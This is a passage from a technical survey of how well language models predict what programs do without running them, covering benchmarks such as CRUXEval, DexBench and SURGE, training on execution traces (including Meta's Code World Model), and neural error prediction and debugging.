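|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 800 | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 800 | 81.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 135 | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 135 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| o4-mini | 135 | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 684 | 96.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 684 | 99.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 684 | 99.1% | – |

The scoring differs slightly, since Spiess and colleagues accepted a response if any of the answers in it was right. Even so, GPT-5.2 made only about six errors in 684 functions. CRUXEval is now saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to show which is better.

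### Contamination

CRUXEval's answers have been public since January 2024, so later models may have been trained on them and could reproduce memorized answers without working through the code.

Memorizing the functions alone did not help much in 2024. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 similar examples, half of which used the benchmark's functions with different inputs, but its accuracy levelled off below 70%. Memorizing the exact input-output pairs could help more, but it cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's score, because the model did just as well on the new inputs that Spiess and colleagues generated. GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6% on those inputs.

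To deal with contamination, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records when each problem first appeared, so that testing can be limited to problems newer than a model's training data. Its execution task was built from about 2,000 correct solutions submitted to LeetCode, a programming contest website. Filters similar to CRUXEval's left 479 samples from 85 problems.

A model's score can depend heavily on when the benchmark's problems were published. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model wrote correct programs for about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023, but for almost none from September 2023, the month the model was released. Jain and colleagues saw a similar drop on the execution task.

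All the programs in LiveCodeBench's execution task are correct solutions, so a model that recognizes a problem can predict the output by solving the problem in its own way and ignoring the code, even if it has never seen that particular program. The protection that comes from using new problems also weakens over time, because problems from 2023 were published before the training cutoff of any recent model.

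### Questions about the middle of a run

*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) introduced REval, which tests steps of the run as well as the final output. It asks four questions about a program and an input. For the line `items.append(items[k])` in the function above, they would be:

- Does the line execute? (Yes.)
- What is `items` after it first executes? (`[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6]`.)
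- Which line comes next? (The `for` line.)
- What does the function return?

REval also has a consistency score. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score penalizes a model that answers a later question correctly after getting an earlier one wrong. Such a model may have guessed, or found the output without tracing the program's execution.

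The wording of the prompt also affects the score. *CodeMind* (2024) compared its own output-prediction results with REval's on the programs both used. Every model tested in both scored higher with CodeMind's prompt, which included a worked example.

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, combined a question about what a program does with one about how to make it do something else. Another CRUXEval function illustrates the idea:

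```
1  def f(num):
2      if 0 < num < 1000 and num != 6174:
3          return 'Half Life'
4      return 'Not found'
```

For the input 6173, the function returns `'Not found'` because 6173 is greater than 1000, but GPT-4 consistently answered `'Half Life'`, even with written reasoning. The forward question is which lines execute, and the answer is lines 2 and 4. The backward question is how to change the input so that line 3 executes, for example by replacing 6173 with 500.

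Their benchmark, DexBench, has 445 such pairs of questions. The programs come from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, whose programs have more complicated control flow. A model passes a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The last column below is the product of the two separate scores, which is the score expected if success on one question were independent of success on the other.

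| Model and programs | Forward | Backward | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, CRUXEval | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PythonSaga | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% | 30.0% |

Hasanov and colleagues argue that the joint score is a better measure of whether a model understands how a program runs. But for these two models, the joint score is almost the same as the product of the two separate scores. It should be clearly higher if both answers depended on the same understanding, because a model would then tend to get both right or both wrong. The two questions may test largely separate skills, or many of the errors may be slips that have little to do with the program, such as an answer in the wrong format.

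The backward question is also easier to pass by luck, because an almost random change to the input sometimes reaches another branch. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, never listed the executed lines correctly but found a suitable input for 12.8% of the CRUXEval functions.

### Other languages, slow programs and bugs

*CRUXEval-X* (2024) extends CRUXEval to 19 programming languages. Its pipeline automatically translates each Python function, runs the translation on the original test, and repairs the translation if the test fails. A model's scores in different languages are strongly correlated, but models trained mainly on Python often do poorly in other languages.

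Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025), in *SURGE*, wanted to know whether a language model could replace running code when running it is slow, risky or impossible. They collected 1,160 problems in eight areas and tested 21 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average when models reasoned in writing without seeing worked examples:

| Area | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| Short programs in seven languages | 96.0% in Python, 65.0% in Rust |
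| Contest problems | 82.2% |
| Scientific computing | 63.4% |
| Whole repositories | 62.3% |
| Slow algorithms | 40.7% |
| Proofs in the language Lean | 34.0% |
| Programs with bugs | 62.2% in Python, 16.9% in C++ |
| C++ that depends on the compiler or its settings | 18.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Answers for the short programs and contest problems must match exactly, while the score for buggy programs measures how many words the predicted error message shares with the real one.

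In the set of slow algorithms, accuracy fell as running time increased, and even the best models got hardly any answers right for programs that took more than a second. This is a problem if models are to replace slow programs, one of the uses Lyu and colleagues have in mind. But the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better at long calculations.

SURGE also includes a scaling study, in which Lyu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to predict the errors that Lean reports for incorrect proofs. Larger models learned faster and ended up more accurate, and more training helped at every size. The study covers only Lean proofs, so it is weak evidence about how model size affects predictions of what ordinary programs do.

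The Lean results also show that a weak strategy can look good. Half of the proofs are correct, and smaller models tended to label them all correct. Without written reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 36.4% on this set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.9%, because stronger models often reported errors in correct proofs.

### Code from real projects

CRUXEval's inputs are simple values such as numbers, strings and lists. Functions in real projects often take objects with many parts, and they call functions elsewhere in the project. Liu collected 135 problems from ten Python projects, including Django and scikit-learn, and wrote out each object's contents as text so that a model could read them. On these problems, o4-mini predicted 28.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 91.9% on CRUXEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 34.1%.

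In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked models 480 questions about what happens when particular tests run in 12 Python projects. The models could explore the whole repository and open files, but could not run any code. The typical run executed almost 4,000 lines in seven files.

GPT-5.4, the best of five models, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy varied widely by type of question. It got 81% of the questions right about whether a property held in every test, such as whether a date always had eight characters. It got 70% right about the path through a single function and 26% about paths across several functions.

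In the hardest questions, the model had to trace where values came from by listing every pair of lines in which one sets a variable and the other later uses that value. One run of a SymPy function had 44 such pairs, but GPT-5.4 listed 260, partly because it included helper functions that the question had excluded. GPT-5.4 answered only 7% of these questions correctly when they concerned a single test.

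An answer counts as wrong even if it misses only one pair. But Taherkhani and colleagues checked all 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and found that only 7% were near misses or differed from the correct answer only in format.

### One program with a short and a long input

Programs from real projects differ from CRUXEval's in many ways, so a lower score on them does not show which difference caused it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, instead compares two runs of the same program. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. LiveCodeBench's hard problems account for 318 cases, another collection of contest problems for 22, and textbook algorithms for 30. The other 30 are different inputs to one routine in NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs.

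Each case has four tasks. In two, the model predicts the program's final output, once for an input that leads to a short run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. The other two use the longer run, and the model predicts the values of several variables at a point during a loop in one task and just after the loop ends in the other.

The paper's example is a solution to a contest problem called abc310_e. It reads a string `S` of zeros and ones. Shortened and with simpler variable names, it works like this:

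```
a = b = total = 0
for bit in S:
    if bit == '0':
        a, b = 1, a + b
    else:
        a, b = b, a + 1
    total += b
print(total)
```

The short input is 00110, and the program prints 9:

| Character | `a` afterwards | `b` afterwards | `total` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The long input is 01 repeated 501 times, and the program prints 251502. The other two tasks ask for `total` and `b`, two variables in the original program. After 501 of the 1,002 passes through the loop, `total` is 63250 and `b` is 500. After the loop, `total` is 251502 and `b` is 2.

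A model can answer the long questions without going through all 1,002 passes. With this input, the $k$-th zero adds $2(k-1)$ to `total` and every one adds 2, so each repetition of 01 adds $2k$. After $n$ repetitions,

$$\text{total} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} 2k = n(n+1)$$

For $n = 501$ this gives 501 × 502 = 251502. A model that notices the pattern can calculate the exact answer without following every pass, so a correct answer does not show which method it used.

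The seven settings come from four models. "High" and "off" refer to the amount of reasoning requested.

| Setting | Short run | Long run | During the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| glm-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| qwen3.8-27b, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
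| gpt-5.6-sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With reasoning, the four models score within 11 points of each other on short runs but up to 33 points apart on long ones, so long runs separate strong models much better. OpenAI has since released stronger models than gpt-5.6-sol, and these would probably score higher.

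The researchers warn that factors other than a longer run may contribute to the drop from 93.0% to 77.0%. A longer input can also change which branches the program takes, how large the numbers get and how long the answer is. In the example, the answer has one digit for the short input and six for the long one, and the model also has to keep count across a string of 1,002 characters. The questions about variables also use a changed program and require a particular answer format.

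They also looked for a relation between errors and the size of the computation. One of their measures was the cumulative state load, which adds up the size of the program state $S_t$ over all steps:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

After adjustment for task type, model and program source, neither a longer trace nor a larger peak state was clearly linked to more errors. Adding $L$ did not help explain the errors either. The analysis compares each task only with others of the same type, so it leaves out the gap between short and long tasks. Still, it suggests that the number of steps is a poor guide to which programs a model will get wrong.

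Every model failed all or nearly all of the tasks based on the NetworkX routine, which finds a minimum-cost flow through a network. The routine's 30 inputs gave 120 tasks. The best setting got six right, none of which asked for the values of variables, and the other six settings got none right. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but these results show that strong performance on contest programs does not carry over to all real code.

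### With and without reasoning

Reasoning made a larger difference than the choice of model. Across all four tasks, it raised the score of gpt-5.6-sol from 25.2% to 74.8%, deepseek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 63.8%, and qwen3.8-27b from 6.3% to 39.4%. With reasoning, even qwen3.8-27b scored higher than gpt-5.6-sol did without it. This fits the theoretical results on written intermediate steps.

Many of the correct answers without reasoning were probably guesses. Qwen3.8-27b did no worse on long runs than on short ones, which would be strange if it were executing the programs. On the questions about variables, which are hard to guess because several values must be right at once, it got none of 800 correct.

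Comparing the short and long runs of each Python program also suggests that models guess more without reasoning. With reasoning, models were right on the short run and wrong on the long one in 339 cases, and the reverse in only 26. Without reasoning, the figures were 189 and 121. A model that mostly guesses will often get the long run right by chance after missing the short one.

The size of the gap depends partly on how each company defines its reasoning settings. For gpt-5.6-sol, "off" was a request for minimal reasoning. The researchers could not see how much computation any of the models used.

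Training a model to reason does not always raise its score. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 36.4% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, and a version further trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 predicted 64.9%. But on DexBench's CRUXEval programs, the reasoning model QwQ-32B passed 11.4% of the pairs on its first attempt, while the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B passed 18.1%. On the HumanEval programs, QwQ-32B passed 13% and Qwen2.5-32B passed 8%.

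The October 2026 paper includes a small experiment on the errors that remain when a model reasons. The researchers gave gpt-5.6-sol a correct rule about each of 12 difficult programs, such as a formula for how a value changes from one pass to the next. With three attempts per program, the rule raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 26 out of 36. When the model also had to show its reasoning, the number stayed at 24. In some of its answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake, lost track of the variables or miscopied a number.

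## 2023 to 2026: training language models on execution traces

Language models learn about execution mostly from source code and what people write about it, which usually omit the intermediate states of a run. Nye and colleagues showed in 2021 that training on traces helps a model predict outputs. From 2023 on, several groups trained models on millions of traces to make predictions more accurate. Many also expected that learning what code does would help a model write better code.

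### CodeExecutor

Liu and colleagues trained CodeExecutor, a 12-layer transformer, to write a program's complete trace. To get enough programs that run, they took solutions to programming contests and changed them automatically, for example by replacing a number, turning `<=` into `>`, or reversing the direction of a loop. They kept every changed version that still ran, along with its trace, which gave them 2.8 million examples. They trained the model first on nine million single lines of code, then added 3.4 million programs based on Python's official tutorial, and finally added the contest programs.

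On contest problems that were not in the training data, CodeExecutor predicted 48.1% of outputs and 33.4% of complete traces correctly. Training on all three kinds of data at once gave 45.9% and 31.0%, so the curriculum helped only a little. Keeping the easier examples in the training data mattered more. One version of the model got 79.5% of the tutorial outputs right, but after further training on contest programs alone it got 7.9%.

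Two programmers checked 50 of CodeExecutor's traces by hand. The model handled 57 of 60 conditional statements correctly, but only 10 of 19 string operations. Much larger models have since had the same weakness with string operations.

Liu and colleagues also used the model to choose among programs written by OpenAI's Codex. For each HumanEval problem, they kept the 50 of 200 programs whose predicted outputs were closest to the expected ones. This raised the share of correct programs from 12.5% to 17.9%.

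### Three ways to write down a loop

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) compared several trace formats in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, calling their approach Execution Tuning. They collected about 300,000 Python functions and generated an average of six inputs for each, partly with a language model and partly by fuzzing (trying many automatically generated inputs). They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 1.5 million runs.

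The formats differ in how much the model has to write and how much of it stays in view. The following function illustrates this:

```
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for k in nums:
        total += k
    return total
```

The table shows the first six steps for the input `[2, 0, 0]`. It leaves out `nums`, which the full and dynamic scratchpads also contain, because `nums` never changes.

| Line executed | Full scratchpad adds | Compact scratchpad adds | Dynamic scratchpad now contains |
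|---|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | total = 0 | total = 0 | total = 0 |
| `for k in nums` | total = 0, k = 2 | k = 2 | total = 0, k = 2, item 1 |
| `total += k` | total = 2, k = 2 | total = 2 | total = 2, k = 2, item 1 |
| `for k in nums` | total = 2, k = 0 | k = 0 | total = 2, k = 0, item 2 |
| `total += k` | total = 2, k = 0 | no change | total = 2, k = 0, item 2 |
| `for k in nums` | total = 2, k = 0 | no change | total = 2, k = 0, item 3 |

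The full scratchpad is the format Nye and colleagues used in 2021, and the compact scratchpad records only the variables that change. Both keep the earlier steps in the text, where the model can use them. The dynamic scratchpad replaces the old state with each new one, so the model's input contains only the program and the current state.

A dynamic scratchpad therefore has to include everything that affects the rest of the run. After both the fourth and sixth steps above, `total` is 2 and `k` is 0, but another item remains in the list after the fourth step and none remains after the sixth. Python does not store its position in the list as an ordinary variable, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added a count of the items used so far.

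They also varied the size of a step. Before running a program, Python translates each line into simpler instructions called bytecode. For `total += k`, these put `total` and then `k` on a stack, add the two, and store the sum. Tracing by bytecode gives the model more steps, but each one is easier.

On CRUXEval, the formats compared as follows:

| Format | Outputs right | Average number of steps |
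|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.3% | 1 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 10.8 lines |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 11.8 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by line | 73.3% | 8.3 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by bytecode | 73.5% | 38.8 instructions |
| Dynamic scratchpad, skipping up to ten lines at a time | 60.8% | 2.9 steps |

All the models in this table were trained on execution, including the one that answered directly. With the compact scratchpad, 76.6% of answers came with a fully correct trace, or about 96% of the correct answers. Correct outputs with incorrect traces were therefore rare, unlike in some of the 2021 experiments.

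Most of the remaining errors involved finding a position in a string or applying a built-in string method. These errors also explain most of the dynamic scratchpad's disadvantage. When a loop goes through a string one character at a time, a model that can see its earlier steps can find the last character it used, but the dynamic model has to count from the beginning every time. Bytecode traces do not help with string errors, because a call to a string method is a single instruction. They did help on MBPP functions with nested loops, where the bytecode version got 78.5% of outputs right, compared with 73.1% for the line version.

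### How errors add up

The dynamic scratchpad model predicted 96.3% of single states correctly on CRUXEval and needed 8.3 lines on average. If errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole run right is

$$0.963^{8.3} \approx 0.73$$

This is almost exactly the measured 73.3%, but the close match is partly luck, because the same calculation fails for bytecode. With 98.8% of states right and 38.8 instructions, it gives 63%, but the model got 73.5% of outputs right. Errors probably cluster in the harder programs, so more of the other programs have no errors.

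The error rate also varies enormously from one kind of program to another. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested their models on longer runs, including a four-bit binary counter and a function based on the Collatz conjecture. The Collatz function halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, and it counts the steps needed to reach 1. There were nine inputs for each function, the largest being 3038:

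| Format | Collatz, correct of 9 | Binary counter, correct of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | 1 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 | 4 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 | 5 |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by line | 8 | 8 |

For the largest input to the binary counter, the dynamic model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a model needs an error rate of about one in 20,000 steps. At the CRUXEval error rate of 3.7%, the chance would be about one in $10^{230}$. The counter repeats a few simple operations on small numbers and does not index into strings, so once a model can do these operations reliably, it can continue for a long time.

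The dynamic scratchpad has another advantage on such runs because it holds a single state, which fits within the models' limit of 8,192 tokens however long the run. A record of 14,055 steps would exceed that limit even with one token per step.

Skipping lines can shorten a run too. One version of the model learned to predict the state up to ten lines ahead and used the prediction it was most confident in. On the Collatz function, it also got eight of nine right and took 39% as many steps. On the binary counter, it got only one right, because its confidence did not reliably indicate which jumps were safe.

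### Meta's Code World Model

Meta released its Code World Model in September 2025. A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to an action. Here, the action is a line of Python and the environment is the interpreter's memory. The model has 32 billion parameters, and its training data include traces of more than 120 million functions, according to *CWM*. The researchers also traced contest solutions and the automated tests of real software projects, and used another language model to rewrite 75 million traces in ordinary language.

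The model writes the current state, then the line that executes next, then the new state, and so on. For the function above, it would begin like this, with the special markers left out:

```
{"nums": "[2, 0, 0]"}                      def f(nums):
{"nums": ".."}                             total = 0
{"nums": "..", "total": "0"}               for k in nums:
{"nums": "..", "total": "..", "k": "2"}    total += k
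{"nums": "..", "total": "2", "k": ".."}    for k in nums:
```

Two dots stand for an unchanged value, so the format resembles a compact scratchpad, and the earlier steps remain in the model's context. Because the model also has to write the next line, every step tests whether it can track the current position in the program.

The model can also predict an output by reasoning in ordinary language. Meta's researchers compared the methods on CRUXEval, both before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, which rewards successful answers:

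| Method | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

In the final model, reasoning in ordinary language is 6.6 points more accurate than a trace but uses more than twice as many tokens, an average of 1,164 compared with 497. Before reinforcement learning, the trace was more accurate. Reinforcement learning rewarded written reasoning about programming, mathematics and software tasks, so reasoning's later lead probably comes from the extra practice. It does not show that a strict trace is a worse way to follow a program.

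Ordinary language has one advantage on long runs because a model can describe a hundred similar passes through a loop in one sentence. Meta's researchers want to combine the two methods, and they see trace prediction as a possible basis for a "neural debugger" that could inspect a run without executing the code.

Meta also tested whether the Code World Model could tell if a program ever stops. The test used 230 short Python programs, half of which stop on every input. For the others, the model had to name an input that makes the program run forever. With written reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size trained without Meta's trace data, both scored 94%, so trace training was not necessary for this task.

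Other groups have used reinforcement learning to train models directly on predicting execution. *CodeReasoner* (2025) used this approach to train a seven-billion-parameter model that was better than GPT-4o at predicting inputs, but not outputs. ExecVerify also rewards a model for correctly identifying the next statement and the values of variables, as recorded in real traces. However, *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that ExecVerify scores these questions separately, so a model can earn rewards for inconsistent answers.

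### Where the Code World Model fails

In *Debugging code world models*, Babak Rahmani (2026) examined the mistakes Meta's model makes when it writes traces. The model got 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs right. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, not counting traces that ran out of space. By these figures, the model failed on more than one in five string outputs and about 7% of the others.

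To separate the effect of strings from that of program structure, Rahmani tested functions nested inside one another, such as `f(g(h(x)))`. With numbers, lists, sets and other types of data, the model got all 70 programs right at a depth of five functions. For strings, Rahmani used 15 functions that the model got right 95.3% of the time on their own. Accuracy fell quickly when the functions were combined:

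| Functions combined | Correct | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The model is clearly worse at applying a function to the result of another function than its performance on single functions would suggest. Rahmani attributes this to the way text is split into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but in the string `a-.-.b` the model receives the tokens `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, none of which is the separator. To split the string at the last `-.`, the model must have learned which characters each token contains. Each string operation can also change how the whole result divides into tokens.

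This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not change the tokens, for example by training a similar model on single characters. Rahmani rewrote the failed programs so that more intermediate values appeared in the trace. This raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 85.0% to 90.4%, though some of the gain could have come from giving the model a second attempt. On the nested string functions, the rewriting added only three to five points.

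Long traces can also exceed the token limit. On CRUXEval, a state and a line together take about 23 tokens, so Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens allows at most about 350 steps. The limit was reached by 0.8% of traces on CRUXEval and 4.1% on HumanEval.

Rahmani also tested long programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of a few variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, even though it wrote out every variable after every line. It usually failed by writing a next line that was not in the program, which made all the later states wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and had the model predict only the new state, it got 90% of 128-step programs right, which corresponds to about one error in 1,200 steps. The model was good at working out what a line does but had trouble finding the next one among many similar lines, even though these programs have no loops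 or branches and the next line is always the one below.

### Does learning execution improve code writing?

Training on traces improves output prediction, but Nye and colleagues found in 2021 that it can make a model slightly worse at writing programs. More recent evidence comes from different kinds of training. In *CODEI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict outputs and inputs by reasoning in ordinary language instead of traces. Absolute Zero, a system by Zhao and colleagues, trains on problems it generates itself.

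| Source | What the model learns to write | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | The state after each step | Recorded traces |
| *CWM* | Each executed line and the state | Recorded traces, mixed with much other data |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning, then an output or input | Answers written by another language model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning, then an output, input or program | Rewards for answers that pass a check in Python |

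Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added traces to ordinary programming examples, so that traces made up 5% or 10% of the data. With 10% compact traces, the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt rose from 56.7% to 58.5%, or three problems out of 164. On MBPP it rose from 52.2% to 53.0%. With 10% dynamic traces, the HumanEval score fell to 53.7%. The researchers judged the effect on code writing inconclusive.

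Training the model to predict outputs made it slightly worse at predicting inputs, and vice versa. Because the two tasks are so closely related, this makes it less surprising that training on either one does little to improve code writing.

The clearest test is an experiment in *CWM* with smaller, eight-billion-parameter models. The researchers trained one model on six trillion tokens, then continued training on another trillion tokens of different data. They measured code writing with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects that a model has to fix by changing the code.

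| Added data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds below | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and recordings of AI agents at work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised the output prediction score by 29.3 points but changed the SWE-bench Verified score by only 0.2 points, which is one problem out of 500. A test of that size could have missed a gain of two or three points. The researchers always added the traces before the agent recordings, so they can't rule out that the recordings helped more because the model had already learned from traces. The full Code World Model scored 53.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but its training included all three kinds of data and a long stage of reinforcement learning, so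 that score isn't evidence that traces improve code writing.

Li and colleagues found broader benefits, though they did not test code writing. They created 3.5 million examples from about 455,000 functions, with answers written by DeepSeek-V2.5. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on these examples before its usual training in following instructions, and its average score on 14 benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 57.2%. Three of the benchmarks test the prediction of outputs or inputs. On the other 11, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the average gain was 2.1 points. Training on the same number of general question-and-answer examples raised the 14-benchmark average to only 55.0%, so the gain did not come merely from more training.

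The gain may not have come from learning to execute programs correctly. Only about half of DeepSeek-V2.5's first answers were right, and Li and colleagues kept the wrong ones in the training data. Training only on right answers gave an average score of 56.5%, while training on a slightly smaller random selection of right and wrong answers gave 56.7%. If accurate execution mattered, removing the wrong answers should have helped. The model may have benefited mainly from practice in reasoning step by step about many different problems.

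Absolute Zero is the only one of these projects with a clear improvement in code writing. A single model invents problems and then solves them. It starts from one function, which returns its input unchanged. For an output prediction problem, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct answer. The model earns a reward for inventing the problem that depends on $\bar r$, the share of its own attempts at the problem that succeed:

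$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.75 for a problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts, and zero for one that it always or never solves. This keeps the problems difficult but solvable, so the model produces its own curriculum.

After this training, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three code-writing benchmarks, and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Most of the improvement in code writing came from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. On an extended version of MBPP, it rose by only 0.3 points.

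In Absolute Zero, the model also practises writing code, both when it solves program synthesis problems and when it invents problems for output or input prediction, so these gains do not show that predicting execution makes a model better at writing code. Reinforcement learning on other subjects can also improve code writing. Zhao and colleagues' method raised the code-writing average of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.1 points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised it by 5.2.

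## Finding errors and debugging without running the code, 2018 to 2026

The evidence that learning to execute code makes a model better at writing it is mixed. Finding mistakes is a more direct use, because many mistakes show up as a wrong value in a variable. Programmers normally see those values by running the program, often in a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its state. Several groups have tried to give networks the same information, first by recording real values and later by predicting them.

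### How much runtime values help

Wang, Singh and Su (2017), in *Dynamic Neural Program Embeddings for Program Repair*, use two sorting functions to show why a program's text can be a poor guide to what it does. Bubble sort and insertion sort can both consist of two nested loops that swap neighbouring numbers, with only small differences in how the loops count. Given the list 8, 5, 1, 4, 3, both functions make eight swaps, but the list passes through different states on the way:

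| After swap | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 1, 8, 4, 3 | 5, 1, 8, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 5, 1, 4, 8, 3 | 1, 5, 8, 4, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 4, 3, 8 | 1, 5, 4, 8, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 8 | 1, 4, 5, 8, 3 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 5, 3, 8 | 1, 4, 5, 3, 8 |

Wang and colleagues ran each program in an interpreter and gave the recorded values of its variables to a recurrent network. The network therefore did not learn to execute programs, but the experiment gives an idea of how much the values help in identifying errors. The network had to name the type of mistake, such as printing a chessboard with the wrong number of rows, in programs from three beginners' exercises. Networks that received the values were right 92.1% to 99.3% of the time, compared with 16.2% to 26.3% for networks that read the program's text or the list of statements in the order they executed.

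The gap is probably larger than it should be. With six to nine types of mistake per exercise, the text networks did little better than guessing, even though some mistakes, such as printing a zero instead of the letter O, are visible in the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that these networks had too little training data. Most of the faulty programs were also made by inserting errors into correct ones.

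The predictions made an existing repair tool much faster because it could try the most likely corrections first. Programs that needed six or seven corrections took about 4 seconds to repair instead of 96.

### Predicting a crash and finding its line

In 2022, Bieber and colleagues extended their 2020 instruction-pointer network to predict whether a Python program will crash, and with what kind of error, without running it. They used 2.4 million programs submitted to programming contests, and ran each one once to find out whether it finished normally or failed in one of 25 ways. The network receives the source code and, in some versions, a description of the input in ordinary language, but not the input itself.

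The following program is adapted from the paper:

```
1  x = int(input())
2  if x > 0:
3      y = 4/3 * x
4  else:
5      y = abs(x)
6  z = y + sqrt(x)
7  <exit>
8  <error>
```

If the input is −3, line 6 fails because `sqrt` does not accept negative numbers. In the 2020 network, the instruction pointer could only move along the normal routes to the exit. The new version adds an error node, and at every step the network also decides how likely each statement is to fail:

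$$b_{t,n,\text{error}},\ 1-b_{t,n,\text{error}} = \text{softmax}(\text{Dense}(a_{t,n}))$$

Here $a_{t,n}$ is the network's proposed hidden state after executing statement $n$. The share $b_{t,n,\text{error}}$ of the pointer's probability at $n$ moves to the error node, and the rest continues to the next statement or splits between two branches. If the program catches its own errors, the error share goes to the code that handles them instead. At the end, the probability at the error node is the predicted chance of a crash, and the network uses the hidden state there to predict the kind of error.

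Suppose the description says the input is an integer from −10 to 10. Ten of the 21 possible numbers are negative, so a well-calibrated network would send about 0.48 of the probability from line 6 to the error node.

Training tells the network only whether a program failed and how, not where. But probability can reach the error node only from particular statements, so the researchers can add up how much came from each one:

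$$P(\text{error at } n) = \sum_t p_{t-1,n}\, b_{t,n,\text{error}}$$

In this formula, $p_{t-1,n}$ is the pointer's probability at statement $n$ before step $t$. The statement with the largest total is the predicted location. This method found the right line for 68.8% of the failing test programs. The best comparison network, a transformer that scored each line and combined the scores, did so for 48.9%. Without descriptions of the input, the figures were 50.8% and 48.2%, so the instruction pointer gave a clear advantage only when the network was given a description of the input.

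The training does not require the network to attribute an error to the right line. In one of the paper's examples, the input is a single line of text. The program's first statement reads that line, and the program crashes when the second statement tries to read another. The network gave the correct kind of error a probability of 98.8%, but it attributed 99.3% of the error to the third statement, which also reads input.

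Accuracy at predicting the outcome differed less between networks:

| Network | Without input description | With input description |
|---|---|---|
| Gated graph network | 62.8% | 68.3% |
| Transformer | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| LSTM | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Instruction-pointer network | 68.3% | 72.0% |
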